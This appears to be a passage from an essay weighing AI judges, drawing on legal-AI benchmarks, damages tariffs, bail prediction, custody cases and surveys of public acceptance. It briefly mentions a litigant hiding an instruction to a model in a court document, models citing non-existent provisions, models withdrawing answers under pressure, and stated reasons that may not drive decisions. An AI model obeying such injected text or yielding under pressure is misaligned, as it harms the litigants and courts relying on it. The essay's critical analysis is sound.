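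The same gap appears in tests of newer models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions. On the multiple-choice questions, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly and the weakest answered 57.7% correctly. When the models had to write answers in their own words, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. That score measures how well an answer matches an expert's, not the share of questions answered correctly.

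Only about half of the legal provisions that the models cited were correct. The others were irrelevant or did not exist. Answers that scored higher for relevance to the question also tended to score lower for accuracy. This is worrying for litigants without lawyers, who can easily see whether an answer addresses their question but may not know whether the provision it cites exists.

Manrique and colleagues gave the models no access to the internet or other tools, and they think access to authoritative sources could make answers more reliable. A court would supply the law rather than rely on a model's memory. The Polish models had a search system to supply the law and still failed, which suggests that search alone is not enough. But those models were older, and a newer one with the same system might pass.

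Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested a task closer to a court's work. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether the state had violated the applicant's rights. They tried a plain prompt, one with a legal expert's step-by-step method, and one with a method the model had drawn from the Court's own guide. Three senior law students then compared the model's reasoning with the Court's.

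The expert's method clearly improved the model's reasoning, which scored an average of 4.45 out of 5 for thoroughness, compared with 3.95 with the plain prompt. The predictions did not improve. In the 22 cases that the students assessed, GPT-5.4 agreed with the Court 17 times with the expert's method, 17 times with the guide and 18 times with the plain prompt. The Court had found a violation in 17 of these cases, so always answering "violation" would have been as accurate as using GPT-5.4 with the expert's method or the guide.

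A difference of one case is too small to show which prompt predicts best. But the study does show that a fuller and better-organised analysis is not a sign that the outcome is right, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to catch a model's mistakes by reading its reasons. Raina and colleagues found the model's analyses complete in structure but shallow in substance. They also made the task easier than the Court's, because they took the facts from the finished judgment and supplied a list of the earlier cases that the Court had cited.

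### What the experiments leave out

In the Cologne case, the hardest question is whether the owner approved the extra work by phone. A judge could question her and the mechanic, ask why neither of them mentioned the call in later messages, and decide whom to believe. None of these experiments tested anything similar. The war crimes and accident cases came with a fixed set of documents, the human rights cases with facts already settled by a court, and the reasonableness questions with almost no facts. A court could build a system that asks both parties follow-up questions, but the results so far give little idea of how well it would judge the answers.

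The tests also have no litigants who are trying to win. A party who knew that a model would read the file could bury a weak claim under pages of confident argument, forge an invoice, or hide an instruction to the model in a document. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* covers part of this problem by having another model write the arguments for each side. Real parties would also learn from thousands of earlier decisions which phrases tended to succeed. A test with a single prompt and a single reply also cannot address Bell's worry about models that withdraw an answer under pressure.

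Researchers have more often tested repeated runs and changes of wording, but they have mostly varied their own prompts. In court the wording comes from the parties, and one may write clearly while the other rambles, misspells legal terms and leaves the main point until last. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) note in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* that the order of evidence can influence even judges in criminal cases. To test whether wording or order affects a model's decisions, a court could take decided cases, rewrite the parties' statements in better and worse prose, reorder the documents and count how often the winner changes.

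Such a programme would produce far more output than human experts could easily mark, and the evidence for using another model as the marker is mixed. In the Polish study, models' marks often differed from the committee's, and Raina and colleagues found only weak agreement between models and their human assessors. Manrique and colleagues had more success, but they were checking whether a model and human experts ranked the 15 systems in the same order. A model can rank systems correctly and still miss a serious mistake in an individual judgment.

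The models keep changing. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 before Raina and colleagues finished their work on GPT-5.4, and newer models have since superseded most of the others in these experiments. The Polish result in particular is weak evidence of what a current model could do. But the Colombian results are recent, and show that a model can be excellent at choosing the right answer from a list and still poor at writing one. A court would need results for the exact version it planned to use, and would have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier replaced that version.

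### Volokh's persuasion test

In 2019, before any of these models existed, the American law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a general test for machine judges. He argued in *Chief Justice Robots* that courts should evaluate a machine's results rather than its internal process. The machine and perhaps ten average human performers would carry out the same tasks, and a panel of experts would assess their work without knowing which was the machine's. The machine would be good enough for the job if it did at least as well as the average human. A candidate for a supreme court would have to match experienced appeal judges, while a candidate for a trial court would only have to match the average trial judge.

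The panel would judge the program's opinions by whether they are persuasive. Volokh reasons that a program able to write persuasive briefs could write one for each possible outcome and then choose the most persuasive. If its opinion persuades the experts, they have by definition concluded that the result is correct. He would first have the program draft opinions for human judges. If they consistently adopted its drafts, it could start deciding cases itself. This last step assumes that judges adopt drafts because they are good, not because approving them is easier than rewriting them.

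Volokh's test avoids comparing machines with an ideal judge who does not exist. Some evidence suggests that models could do well on it. Posner said in his lecture that models produce polished opinions that can be hard to tell from human ones. The University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) describes a blind experiment in which sixteen US law professors rated AI's short answers to contract law questions higher than those of their colleagues. But these answers were for students, and were much simpler than a judgment on contested evidence.

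The Polish exam is closer to what Volokh had in mind, because real examiners marked the models' full judgments, and they failed them. But the models had to reach a pass mark, whereas Volokh's standard was an average member of the Chamber. Karp and colleagues also question using an average standard in law, where they think the aim should be "always correct". No human judge meets that standard either, but an average can hide a rare but disastrous mistake, such as relying on a law that does not exist, and a court should count such mistakes separately.

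A more basic problem is that a persuasive opinion can be wrong. The Colombian results show how easily an answer can seem relevant while misstating the law. Volokh's use of experts reduces this danger if they have time to check every citation and do not judge by style. But they would see only the opinion and the material in front of them, so if the model had accepted a forged invoice as genuine, its opinion might still convince them. Volokh limits the persuasion criterion to questions of law and its application to the facts, and says that fact-finding needs a different test. Many small claims depend mainly on the facts, so his test would leave out much of what a machine would have to do to decide them.

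### Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that results are not enough. He imagines a "syntax monster" that can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write, purely from patterns in other texts. Suppose its judgment orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The monster's true explanation would be that certain words tend to follow certain other words. That may explain how the judgment came about, but it does not justify making Tom pay.

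This would not matter for some jobs. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because people expect a forecast only to be accurate. A legal decision needs a normative rationale, a reason that at least attempts to show why the outcome is right. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that any AI that works by finding correlations will lack such a rationale, however accurate it becomes. If he is right, better scores in experiments could never answer the objection.

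A language model gives legal reasons when asked. In the Cologne case it would cite the missing record of the call, not the frequency of words. The objection therefore depends on the claim that the decision does not rest on the written reason. Posner similarly said in his lecture that it is unclear whether the reasons a model gives are the motivations for its decisions. Katz and Zamir's results offer some support, because requiring the models to give reasons had little effect on their decisions. Raina and colleagues also point out that GPT-5.4 did much of its reasoning before answering, in a hidden stage that OpenAI does not fully disclose.

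The war crimes experiment suggests the opposite. GPT-4o's decisions changed when Posner and Saran changed the precedent, but not when they changed the defendant's portrayal. Whatever was happening inside the model, its decisions depended on something the law treats as a reason and not on something it treats as irrelevant. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could reply that this is still only correlation. No experiment could refute that reply, because it is about what counts as having a reason, not how the model behaves.

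Ebrahimi Afrouzi's standard is also hard for human judges to meet. The judges in the war crimes experiment responded to how the defendant was portrayed, and Posner describes a general gap between how judges publicly justify decisions and how they make them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that a human judge's rationale may fail to justify the outcome, and asks only that it be the right kind of answer to Tom's question. But if a judge decides out of sympathy and then writes about precedent, Tom gets the right kind of answer and, as with the machine, still doesn't learn why he lost.

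Whether a model's stated reasons affect its decisions is a more useful question for a court than the philosophical dispute, and the court can test it without settling that dispute. If the model's stated reason for ruling against the garage is that the garage had no record of the call, a tester can add a record and run the case again. If the owner still wins and the model gives a different, equally fluent reason, the missing record probably did not decide the case.

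## Which money disputes could go to a machine first

The best question to give a machine first is probably a narrow one about an amount, where the parties agree on the facts and the law sets a fixed scale. Few whole disputes are that simple. Vos most often gives the example of personal injury damages, and said in 2025 that nobody could really tell him why an AI should not assess them. For some injuries the calculation is almost trivial, but the parties usually disagree about something other than the calculation.

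### What makes a dispute suitable

A machine has the best chance of deciding correctly if the documents contain the facts and a rule determines the result from those facts. A passenger's claim for a long flight delay comes close to meeting both conditions. UK law sets the compensation by the distance and the length of the delay, and airport records show when the plane landed. But the airline does not have to pay if extraordinary circumstances caused the delay, so someone has to judge whether a technical fault or staff shortage was extraordinary.

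Where no rule fixes the amount, a large number of consistent past awards can partly substitute for one. If judges have awarded anything from £5,000 to £15,000 for much the same injury, a program can calculate the average, but there may be no going rate for it to learn because the judges disagree about what the injury is worth.

Two other features, a small sum and a winner who can pay it back, limit the harm when the machine is wrong, but they don't make the case easier to decide. The Cologne garage's €900 claim depended on a phone call that nobody recorded, while a £50,000 claim for unpaid invoices may come with a signed contract and a receipt for every delivery.

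A small claim can also matter a great deal to one of the parties. For a tenant, £900 may be a month's rent, while the company suing her may barely notice it. If she pays and then wins on appeal six months later, the refund will come too late for the rent she missed, and she may not get it at all if the company has become insolvent.

Small errors also add up when one party appears in many cases. Suppose a program undervalued 100,000 claims against insurers by £50 each. The insurers would save £5 million, and few claimants would have enough at stake to appeal. A court that limited machine decisions to small claims would therefore still need to check for errors that consistently favoured one side.

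### A minor whiplash injury

Whiplash is a neck, back or shoulder injury from a sudden jerk of the body, often in a car crash. In England and Wales, a statutory tariff fixes the damages for pain, suffering and loss of amenity (the loss of ordinary enjoyment of life) if the injury comes from a road accident and lasts no more than two years. *The Whiplash Injury (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) set these amounts for accidents on or after 31 May 2025:

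| How long the injury lasts | Whiplash only | Whiplash with minor psychological injury |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | £275 | £300 |
| Over 3 and up to 6 months | £565 | £595 |
| Over 6 and up to 9 months | £965 | £1,025 |
| Over 9 and up to 12 months | £1,510 | £1,595 |
| Over 12 and up to 15 months | £2,335 | £2,435 |
| Over 15 and up to 18 months | £3,445 | £3,550 |
| Over 18 and up to 24 months | £4,830 | £4,975 |

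The new whiplash tariff amounts are about 15% higher than the old ones (Official Injury Claim, *Revised whiplash tariff now approved*, 2025). A minister told the House of Lords that they should apply until the next review in 2027 (Parallel Parliament, *Whiplash Injury (Amendment) Regulations 2025 Debate*, 2025).

Suppose a van hits a woman's car from behind in March 2026. A medical report gives the duration of her neck pain as seven months and notes that she has become mildly anxious about driving. If the van driver's insurer accepts all of this, the tariff award is £1,025. A simple program can look up that figure without a language model.

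The insurer may instead argue that she recovered in five months, which would reduce the award to £595. Whiplash often doesn't show on scans, so the doctor has to rely heavily on what she says about her pain. The tariff also rises in steps. An injury lasting one day more than six months is worth £400 more than one lasting exactly six, so a small doubt about her honesty or memory can change the award by a large proportion.

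The insurer could also argue that her pain came from an older injury, that the crash was too gentle to hurt anyone, or that she caused the crash by braking for no reason. The tariff doesn't help resolve any of these arguments. It also doesn't cover her lost earnings or car repairs, although payslips and invoices may settle those.

Some parts of the calculation also need judgment. A court can increase the tariff amount by up to 20% in exceptional cases, which for this claimant would be at most an extra £205, but no table defines "exceptional". Keoghs' *Parliamentary process for updated whiplash tariff* notes that the 2025 changes kept the 20% limit. If she had also hurt her knee, the court would have to value that injury separately. The UK Supreme Court held in *Hassam v Rabot* (2024) that a judge should add the two amounts and then consider whether to reduce the total because both cover some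 of the same suffering.

The tariff makes whiplash claims easier to automate because judges no longer do most of the valuation. Pump Court Chambers' *Latest whiplash regulations effective from 31 May 2025* reports that claimants' representatives widely agree the amounts remain far too low. They have an interest in higher awards, but if they are right, a program that applied the tariff perfectly would underpay every claimant. A government could make many more disputes suitable for machines by writing tariffs for them, but people with unusual losses would bear much of the cost.

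### An injury valued within a bracket

For most other injuries, judges in England and Wales start from the Judicial College Guidelines, which sort injuries by body part and severity and give a range of damages for each group. The ranges reflect past awards, and a judge may depart from them.

Suppose a cyclist breaks his wrist, and the compensation bracket is £6,000 to £12,000 if it recovers almost fully and £12,000 to £24,000 if it stays stiff. Software could quickly find similar cases and adjust their awards for inflation. If a court awarded £10,000 for a similar injury some years ago and prices have since risen by 25%, the equivalent today is £12,500.

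Somebody has to decide what is wrong with the wrist before making that comparison. One surgeon expects arthritis and another does not. The cyclist says he cannot lift a saucepan, but the insurer has a video of him carrying a suitcase. The video may show that he is lying, or that he had one good day and suffered for it the next. Whether he is lying affects more than the choice of bracket, because an English court will normally dismiss a whole injury claim, including the genuine part, if the claimant has been fundamentally dishonest about it.

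A court could have a judge decide these questions and use software to calculate the amount. That would make awards more consistent, but it might not save much time, because the judge would still have to hold the hearing, which is the slow part. Many cases already settle when both sides accept one medical report and disagree only about the amount, and a quick, impartial figure might persuade more parties to settle.

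### The French experience

A report by the Club des Juristes, a French legal think tank, has strengthened Vos's belief that machines will take on this work. The report, which he cited in April 2026, recommended that courts consider algorithmic systems, including AI, in compensation cases such as personal injury. By Vos's account, the Club thinks assessing damages is largely mechanical once the machine has access to every relevant recent decision. The recommendation, as he quotes it, does not specify whether the software should advise a judge or replace one. Providing that access is also difficult, as the French justice ministry had already found with a project called DataJust.

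The Ministère de la justice's *Décret n° 2020-356 du 27 mars 2020* (2020) authorised the ministry to spend two years developing an algorithm from court decisions. *Datajust*, by ministry official Deleris (2020), explains that compensation awards varied widely and the ministry wanted to make them more uniform. The algorithm would help produce an indicative scale of compensation, which victims could compare with an insurer's offer and judges could consult, but it was not meant to decide cases. In a reply to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale, the ministry said it was testing a scale for non-financial losses such as pain and disfigurement. This choice was sensible in one respect, because nobody can prove the correct amount for a scar, and so fairness depends largely on treating similar scars alike.

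The ministry collected decisions from 2017 to 2019. Six lawyers labelled them to train software to extract the injury, the sums each side had proposed and the amount the court awarded. *DataJust* (2022), a presentation by the ministry's civil law department (the Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau), lists the problems. Some decisions left out the victim's date of birth or the severity rating for a type of loss. Others awarded compensation for losses missing from the standard French list, such as missed schooling.

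The amount a court awards can be lower than the value it puts on the injury. For example, a court might value an injury at €10,000 but award €6,000 because the victim was 40% to blame. A program that recorded €6,000 as the value of the injury would set too low a figure for the next victim, who may have done nothing wrong. The DataJust team dealt with this by having people enter the full amount by hand.

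The ministry abandoned the project in January 2022, according to a report in Acteurs Publics that ActuIA relayed. Two weeks earlier, France's highest administrative court had rejected a legal challenge to the decree. The reported reasons for abandoning the project were the complexity of the work, the effort needed to study bias in the algorithm, and the absence of first-instance decisions from the data. That June, the ministry gave a similar assessment, saying that each decision contained a great many relevant details and that only a limited number of decisions were available. It said the work still needed extensive human supervision, and even then the team could not guarantee fully reliable results with the techniques of the time.

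DataJust ended before ChatGPT appeared, and a current language model would probably be much better at detecting that a judge had reduced an award for the victim's fault. But it could not recover a date of birth that the judge never wrote down, or learn from cases that settled privately. The cases that reach judgment are probably unusual, because the parties could not agree on them. A court that wanted reliable figures might do better to have judges start recording the injury, the award before any reduction, and the reduction in separate fields, and wait a few years for enough data.

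### Valuing a minority shareholder's shares

Some commercial disputes seem suitable because nearly all the evidence is in accounts and contracts. For example, if the majority owners of a company treat a minority shareholder unfairly, an English court can order them to buy her shares at a fair price. A common way to set the price is to multiply the company's annual profit by a number based on what buyers pay for similar businesses, and then take her percentage of the result.

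Suppose a minority shareholder owns 25% of a company with a yearly profit of £400,000. At 5 times profit, the company is worth £2 million and her shares £500,000. Her accountant argues for a multiple of 7 and says the majority owner has overpaid himself by £100,000 a year, so the true profit is £500,000. That would make her shares worth £875,000. The majority owner's accountant keeps the lower numbers and takes 40% off the value of her shares, leaving £300,000, because an outside buyer would pay less for a stake that carries no control. Both accountants used the same accounts and did the arithmetic correctly.

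A judge has to choose between these assumptions, and some of them depend on facts outside the accounts. English courts usually refuse the discount if the owners ran the company as a kind of partnership based on personal trust. To find out whether they did, the judge may have to hear what the founders promised each other years ago. The judge may also have to choose a different valuation date if the majority's misconduct reduced the company's value. If the company mainly owns property, the judge may have to value its assets instead of its profits.

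Software could still show the parties how much each assumption changes the price, and they might stop arguing about those that barely affect it. Shareholders can also remove much of the uncertainty by agreeing on a valuation method, a valuation date and a rule about discounts when they set up the company. A machine could then do most of the valuation, although the amount in dispute would often be too large for a first trial of machine decisions.

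### When judges are already predictable

Another way to look for suitable cases is to find which human decisions a simple program can predict. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The magistrates had to choose between releasing a defendant on a personal bond, without payment up front, and requiring a secured bond, which the defendant has to pay for.

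A separate decision tree was built for each magistrate, using a short series of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age, earlier warrants and pending charges. No tree needed more than five questions to reach a decision. For 17 of the magistrates, the tree matched at least 85% of their decisions.

That figure somewhat overstates the trees' accuracy, because Manchanda and colleagues had first removed the cases that none of their good models could explain, about 18% of the total. If a tree matched 85% of a magistrate's decisions in the remaining cases and failed on all the excluded ones, it would match only about 70% overall. The magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so a program that always refused would have scored quite well. The researchers therefore also reported a measure that gives equal weight to both outcomes, and several trees still scored above 90%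 on it.

The excluded cases are the most useful part of the study for a court considering automation. The researchers read a sample of 100 and found that all involved recording errors or information missing from the data. One defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. Two family assault cases had the same charge, but one attack was much more violent. The magistrates learned these facts from the papers or at the hearing, and a program working only from the database would have missed them.

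Even if a program matched all of the magistrate's decisions, that would show only that it could copy the magistrate. A magistrate who always treats young defendants too harshly is easy to predict, and a program trained on those decisions would repeat the harshness. Its decisions might also carry more authority because they looked objective. The same could happen with damages if judges had long undervalued a type of injury.

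The magistrates also differed from one another. Manchanda and colleagues found that decisions in similar cases agreed 76% of the time when the same magistrate made them, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates did. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. Using a single program would end these differences, which is an advantage, but someone would first have to choose which magistrate's rule it should follow, or write a better one.

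Manchanda and colleagues suggest using the trees to train magistrates and expose inconsistent treatment. They do not propose replacing judges. Bail would in any case be a poor place to start with machine-made decisions, however predictable the magistrates are, because a court cannot give back days that someone has wrongly spent in jail.

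## Decisions about children and other personal matters

In 2023, Vos named children's welfare as the kind of decision people were unlikely ever to accept from a machine, but he has since become less sure. The better arguments for human judges in these cases are that a mistake may be permanent and that the child, unlike the parties to a commercial dispute, cannot agree to take the risk. A court that wrongly orders someone to pay a debt can later order a refund, but it cannot give a child back the years she spent in the wrong home. Several of the usual arguments are weaker than they look, because human judges have the same failings as AI.

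### What a court decides about a child

When separated parents in England and Wales disagree, a judge can decide where their child lives, how often she sees each of them, and other questions such as which school she attends. When a local authority thinks a child is in danger at home, it can ask the court to place her in care and, in the most serious cases, to approve her adoption against her parents' wishes. Before making a care order, the court must find that she is suffering or likely to suffer significant harm, usually because of the care her parents give her.

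The court must treat the child's welfare as its paramount consideration. Courts in many countries apply a similar test, usually called the best interests of the child. English judges use a statutory checklist that includes the child's wishes (in light of her age and understanding), her needs, any harm she has suffered or may suffer, the likely effect of a change, and how well each parent can look after her. The factors have no set weights. A judge settles the disputed facts, then compares the realistic options for that particular child.

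Suppose a seven-year-old girl's separated parents both live in Leeds. Her mother has a job offer in Cornwall, near the grandparents, and wants to take her there. Her father sees her every Wednesday and every other weekend, which would be impossible at that distance. The girl says she wants to stay near her friends. Both parents look after her well. The judge could let her move and give her father long holidays with her, or decide that she should live with him if her mother goes.

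### Maintenance by formula, residence by judgment

Many countries use a formula to calculate child maintenance, the money that one parent pays the other towards a child's costs. In a simplified version of the British formula, a father who earns £700 a week pays 12%, or £84, for one child. If the child stays with him for at least 52 nights a year, he pays a seventh less, or £72. Software can easily do this calculation, although the parents may still argue about whether he has hidden some of his income.

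No country is known to use a similar calculation to decide where a child should live, but courts have used simple rules for this before. English law in the early nineteenth century gave a married father almost automatic custody, and many American courts later presumed that young children belonged with their mothers. A very basic program could have applied either rule. Lawmakers and judges gave up both rules largely because neither took account of the individual child. Some American states now presume that equal time with each parent is best, but a judge can depart from that presumption.

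Maintenance also raises difficult questions, but it is easier to automate because legislators will accept a rough answer about money. A formula that sets payments £10 a week too low for an unusual family does limited harm. The formula also depends on the harder decision about where the child lives. If the girl moves to Cornwall and spends only 40 nights a year with her father, a program can work out that he owes the full £84, but not whether she should have moved.

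### Arguments for a human judge

Judges could reasonably disagree about whether to let the girl go to Cornwall. In *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, given at Durham University in May 2025, Vos stressed that judging does not always produce a single right answer. He added that machines in some experiments had given equally compelling reasons for opposite results.

This argument is weaker than it seems. If both answers are acceptable, a machine that gives either one has not made a mistake, and it might treat similar families more alike than a group of judges would. But somebody has to choose how much a father's midweek visits matter compared with a mother's career, and a single program would apply that choice to every family in the country. With a language model, the choice might depend on one sentence in the prompt, as it did when researchers told models either to follow the law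 or to do what was just. Parliament could set the weights openly, but it has avoided writing that kind of rule.

A decision about residence is also partly a forecast, because the judge has to estimate whether the girl will settle in Cornwall and whether her father will keep making the journey. Nobody can find out how she would have done under the other order, and family courts rarely learn how children get on even under the orders they make. A program trained on past judgments could therefore learn what judges usually order, but not which orders turned out well for the children.

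Human judges lack the same information, and each has seen far fewer families than a program could study. Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, cite research in which algorithms outperformed people, yet people were often reluctant to rely on them. Researchers could follow children for years after their cases and give both judges and software better evidence. They might find, for example, that children who move far away usually lose touch with the parent who stays behind. That would be useful to know, but it would be a weaker guide in the case of a father who could visit by staying in his brother's spare room in Cornwall.

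Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, a child who can form her own views also has a right to express them in court proceedings that affect her, directly or through a representative. An English judge usually asks an officer of Cafcass, the family courts' advisory service for children, to talk to the child and write a report. The officer could still do this if a machine made the final decision, and some children might find it easier to type something to a computer than to say it to a stranger. But the girl may say she wants to stay in Leeds because her father has told her to, or because she thinks he will be lonely. Someone has to work out what she means, and a short written summary may leave out the hesitation that revealed it.

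The possibility of permanent harm is a more serious objection. Adoption is almost always final. Even a temporary order can become hard to reverse, because a small child who has spent a year with new carers may be attached to them, and a second move could hurt her again. An appeal to a human judge, the main safeguard in Vos's 2023 proposal, therefore protects a child less well than it protects someone who has lost £900. A court can also make a mistake by leaving a child at home, where she may be injured before anyone appeals.

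Delay harms children, so a faster decision-maker would be valuable. Parliament has set a 26-week limit for care cases in England and Wales, and courts often exceed it. But courts need some of that time to gather evidence. If a mother has stopped drinking, the court may want to see whether she is still sober in four months, and an AI would have to wait as well, however quickly it could decide.

### Taking the emotion out

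In his May 2025 speech, Vos called his earlier view on personal decisions "perhaps too unequivocal". Others had persuaded him that some people, though certainly not all, may prefer a machine to take the emotion out of a decision about a child's custody or the end of a life. He still doubted that people would easily accept this.

A parent who expects a judge to be prejudiced might reasonably prefer an AI. For example, a father may think judges favour mothers, or a mother may fear that a judge will dislike her accent. The AI might not be fairer, though, since models have biases too.

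It is also unclear what taking the emotion out would involve. A court should not decide against a mother because the judge finds her irritating, and a well-designed machine could remove the judge's feelings from the decision. But the family's feelings are a large part of the evidence. The court has to weigh the girl's attachment to her father, and a program that ignored it would be applying the law wrongly.

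End-of-life cases raise a similar problem. If doctors and relatives disagree about whether to keep an unconscious patient alive with treatment, an English court decides what is in the patient's best interests. For an adult, the court considers what she would probably have wanted. Her husband may remember her saying that she never wanted to live on a ventilator, while her sister thinks that her religious beliefs would have led her to continue treatment. A language model could search years of her messages for other evidence, but a joke she made to a friend after a sad film is a poor guide to what she would want when dying.

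When a court decides whether to end a patient's treatment, a human judge already spares relatives the guilt of choosing. Relatives might welcome a machine's decision for the same reason, but using a machine would need a further advantage, such as a quicker answer or less suspicion of bias. The court would have to weigh that advantage against the risk of ending treatment wrongly.

An adult could agree in writing, while she is well, to let a machine settle any later dispute about her treatment, but a seven-year-old cannot consent to a machine deciding where she lives. Even if both her parents agreed to it, courts do not treat parents' agreement as conclusive about a child's welfare when a human decides, so they would have little reason to treat it as conclusive about whether a machine should decide.

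Vos still thought in May 2025 that people value human qualities in a judge, such as mercy. He also suggested that in cases about children or the end of life, it may matter less whether the answer is right than whether society accepts the outcome and empathises with it. This is somewhat persuasive where several answers are defensible. But if one parent is dangerous, sending the child home to that parent is plainly wrong, however sympathetic the judge is.

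### A child protection report in Victoria

Language models have already affected evidence in these cases. In the Australian state of Victoria, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges related to sexual offences. The court relies on such reports when it decides whether a child needs protection. OVIC, the state's privacy regulator, describes the case in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

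The child's father had reportedly used a doll for sexual purposes. The worker's report cited the doll as evidence of the parents' strengths, because they had given the child "age-appropriate toys". About a week after the worker submitted the report, a legal officer reviewing it before a further hearing noticed signs that a language model had helped write it. OVIC found that the errors had not changed the department's or the court's decisions about the child. The worker had also disclosed the family's personal details to OpenAI without authority by entering them into ChatGPT.

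A human submitted the report, and ChatGPT did not decide anything here. But a court's decision depends on the information it receives. With only this report, a machine judge would have had little reason to question the sentence about toys, and a human judge might have missed the problem too. To notice it, either judge would have needed to find the family's history elsewhere in the file and connect it to that sentence.

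The incident is weaker evidence about what current models can do, because the worker used an unapproved general chatbot in 2023. A newer model with the full case file might identify why the doll mattered, but no model could if the worker left the allegation out of the prompt. Better models would reduce such errors but not eliminate them, because tired or hurried workers would still choose what to include in the prompt.

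The department reviewed a year of cases from the worker's wider unit and found 100 with signs, though not proof, that someone might have used ChatGPT to draft documents. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, visited the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023, though a visit does not show that someone used it for casework. The department had general policies on privacy and technology but no specific rules about such tools, and it had not blocked them. OVIC ordered it to ban child protection staff from using these tools and to block a list of sites until 5 November 2026.

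### Experiments on public acceptance

Two sets of experiments give a rough idea of how people react to machine judges. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked Americans to read about a man who sought a refund for a camera, release on bail, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and who always lost. Versions of the story differed in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether he had a hearing, and whether he could trace how much each factor had counted. Participants rated how fair the procedure was.

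Yalcin and colleagues asked Americans to imagine going through a divorce that both spouses wanted. Some participants read a simple case, while others read one with either technical complications, such as unequal shares of property, or emotional ones, such as the partner's mental health problems. Participants rated their trust in a human or algorithmic judge and how willing they would be to take the case to court.

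| Experiment | Participants | Type of case | Average rating of the algorithm compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, first | 1,710 | Refund, bail or sentence | Fairness 0.47 lower on a 7-point scale |
| Chen and colleagues, second | 5,086 | Bail | Fairness 0.58 lower on a 7-point scale |
| Yalcin and colleagues, first | 608 | Agreed divorce | Trust 0.93 lower on a 9-point scale; willingness 2.78 lower on an 11-point scale |
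| Yalcin and colleagues, second | 1,214 | Agreed divorce | Trust 0.93 lower on a 9-point scale; willingness 2.94 lower on an 11-point scale |

In the second divorce experiment, the difference in willingness was large, about one standard deviation, and the difference in trust was about half that. Participants preferred the human judge even though they expected the algorithm to be faster and cheaper, so saving time and money may not be enough to persuade people.

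The divorce experiments give weaker support to the idea that emotional cases in particular need a human. Participants trusted the algorithm less when the divorce was emotionally complicated than when it was simple. But in the larger experiment they also trusted the human judge less in the emotional case, and the type of complexity had a small effect compared with the general preference for a human. Technical complications reduced trust in the human judge but not in the algorithm. Emotional details made no detectable difference to how much more willing people were to go before a human than before an algorithm.

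The first experiment by Chen and colleagues also did not find a significantly bigger gap for a manslaughter sentence than for a camera refund, although it could have missed a modest difference. The researchers then examined what might explain the gap in the bail experiment. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of it and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. The sense that the judge understood the man's perspective accounted for only 12%, and that he had a chance to voice his arguments for 2%. These percentages depend on statistical assumptions that the researchers call strong and impossible to verify. If they are roughly right, better evidence of accuracy might do more to persuade people than making the machine appear sympathetic.

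In the bail experiment, a hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29 points on average, and a traceable decision raised it by 0.30. Neither effect differed clearly between human and algorithmic judges. Together they roughly equal the algorithm's disadvantage of 0.58, so participants rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human who offered neither. This could matter for small claims that judges decide on paper. It would help less in a dispute about a child, because parents normally get a hearing before a human already, and an algorithm that offered the same hearing would still be seen as less fair.

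None of these participants was at risk of losing a child, and the experiments predate ChatGPT. More recent research suggests that the type of dispute does matter. *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI* (Fujita and Watamura, 2026) reports two studies in Japan, with 1,384 and 596 participants, in which acceptance varied with the psychological features of the dispute as well as with people's own characteristics. Today's Family Lawyer describes a 2025 survey of 4,100 people in the UK and the US. Almost half were comfortable with AI helping to write a will or review a rental agreement, but only 17% agreed with using it for emotionally complex legal issues. The question was about using AI in general, so support for letting it make the final decision might be lower still.

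Adding a human to AI decision-making seems to reassure people, perhaps too easily. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The gap, people's tendency to see AI judges as less fair than human ones, disappeared when a human reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the human barely examined it. It closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also found that full automation reduced perceived fairness, in an experiment with 264 participants. A family court could therefore gain public acceptance by adding a judge who did very little, without making children any safer.

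### Whether public opinion should decide

Vos compared machine judges with speed cameras. At school he debated whether people would ever accept the cameras, and most participants thought they would not. Drivers now take them for granted. If the only objection to a machine deciding where a child lives is that people dislike the idea, that objection could disappear in the same way, and sooner if machines proved more accurate.

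Public dislike still matters while it lasts, because a family judge usually depends on parents to carry out the order. The mother would have to put the girl on a train to Leeds every holiday for years. If she thought a machine had treated her unfairly, she might find reasons not to, and the father would have to go back to court. But a parent may resent a human judge just as much, and the experiments did not measure whether people obey orders from either.

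Popular acceptance can also be a poor guide to what is right. For much of the twentieth century, many Australians accepted the removal of Aboriginal children from their families, with terrible consequences. A future public comfortable with AI judges might overlook their mistakes too, especially if the families who lost their children were poor or unpopular.

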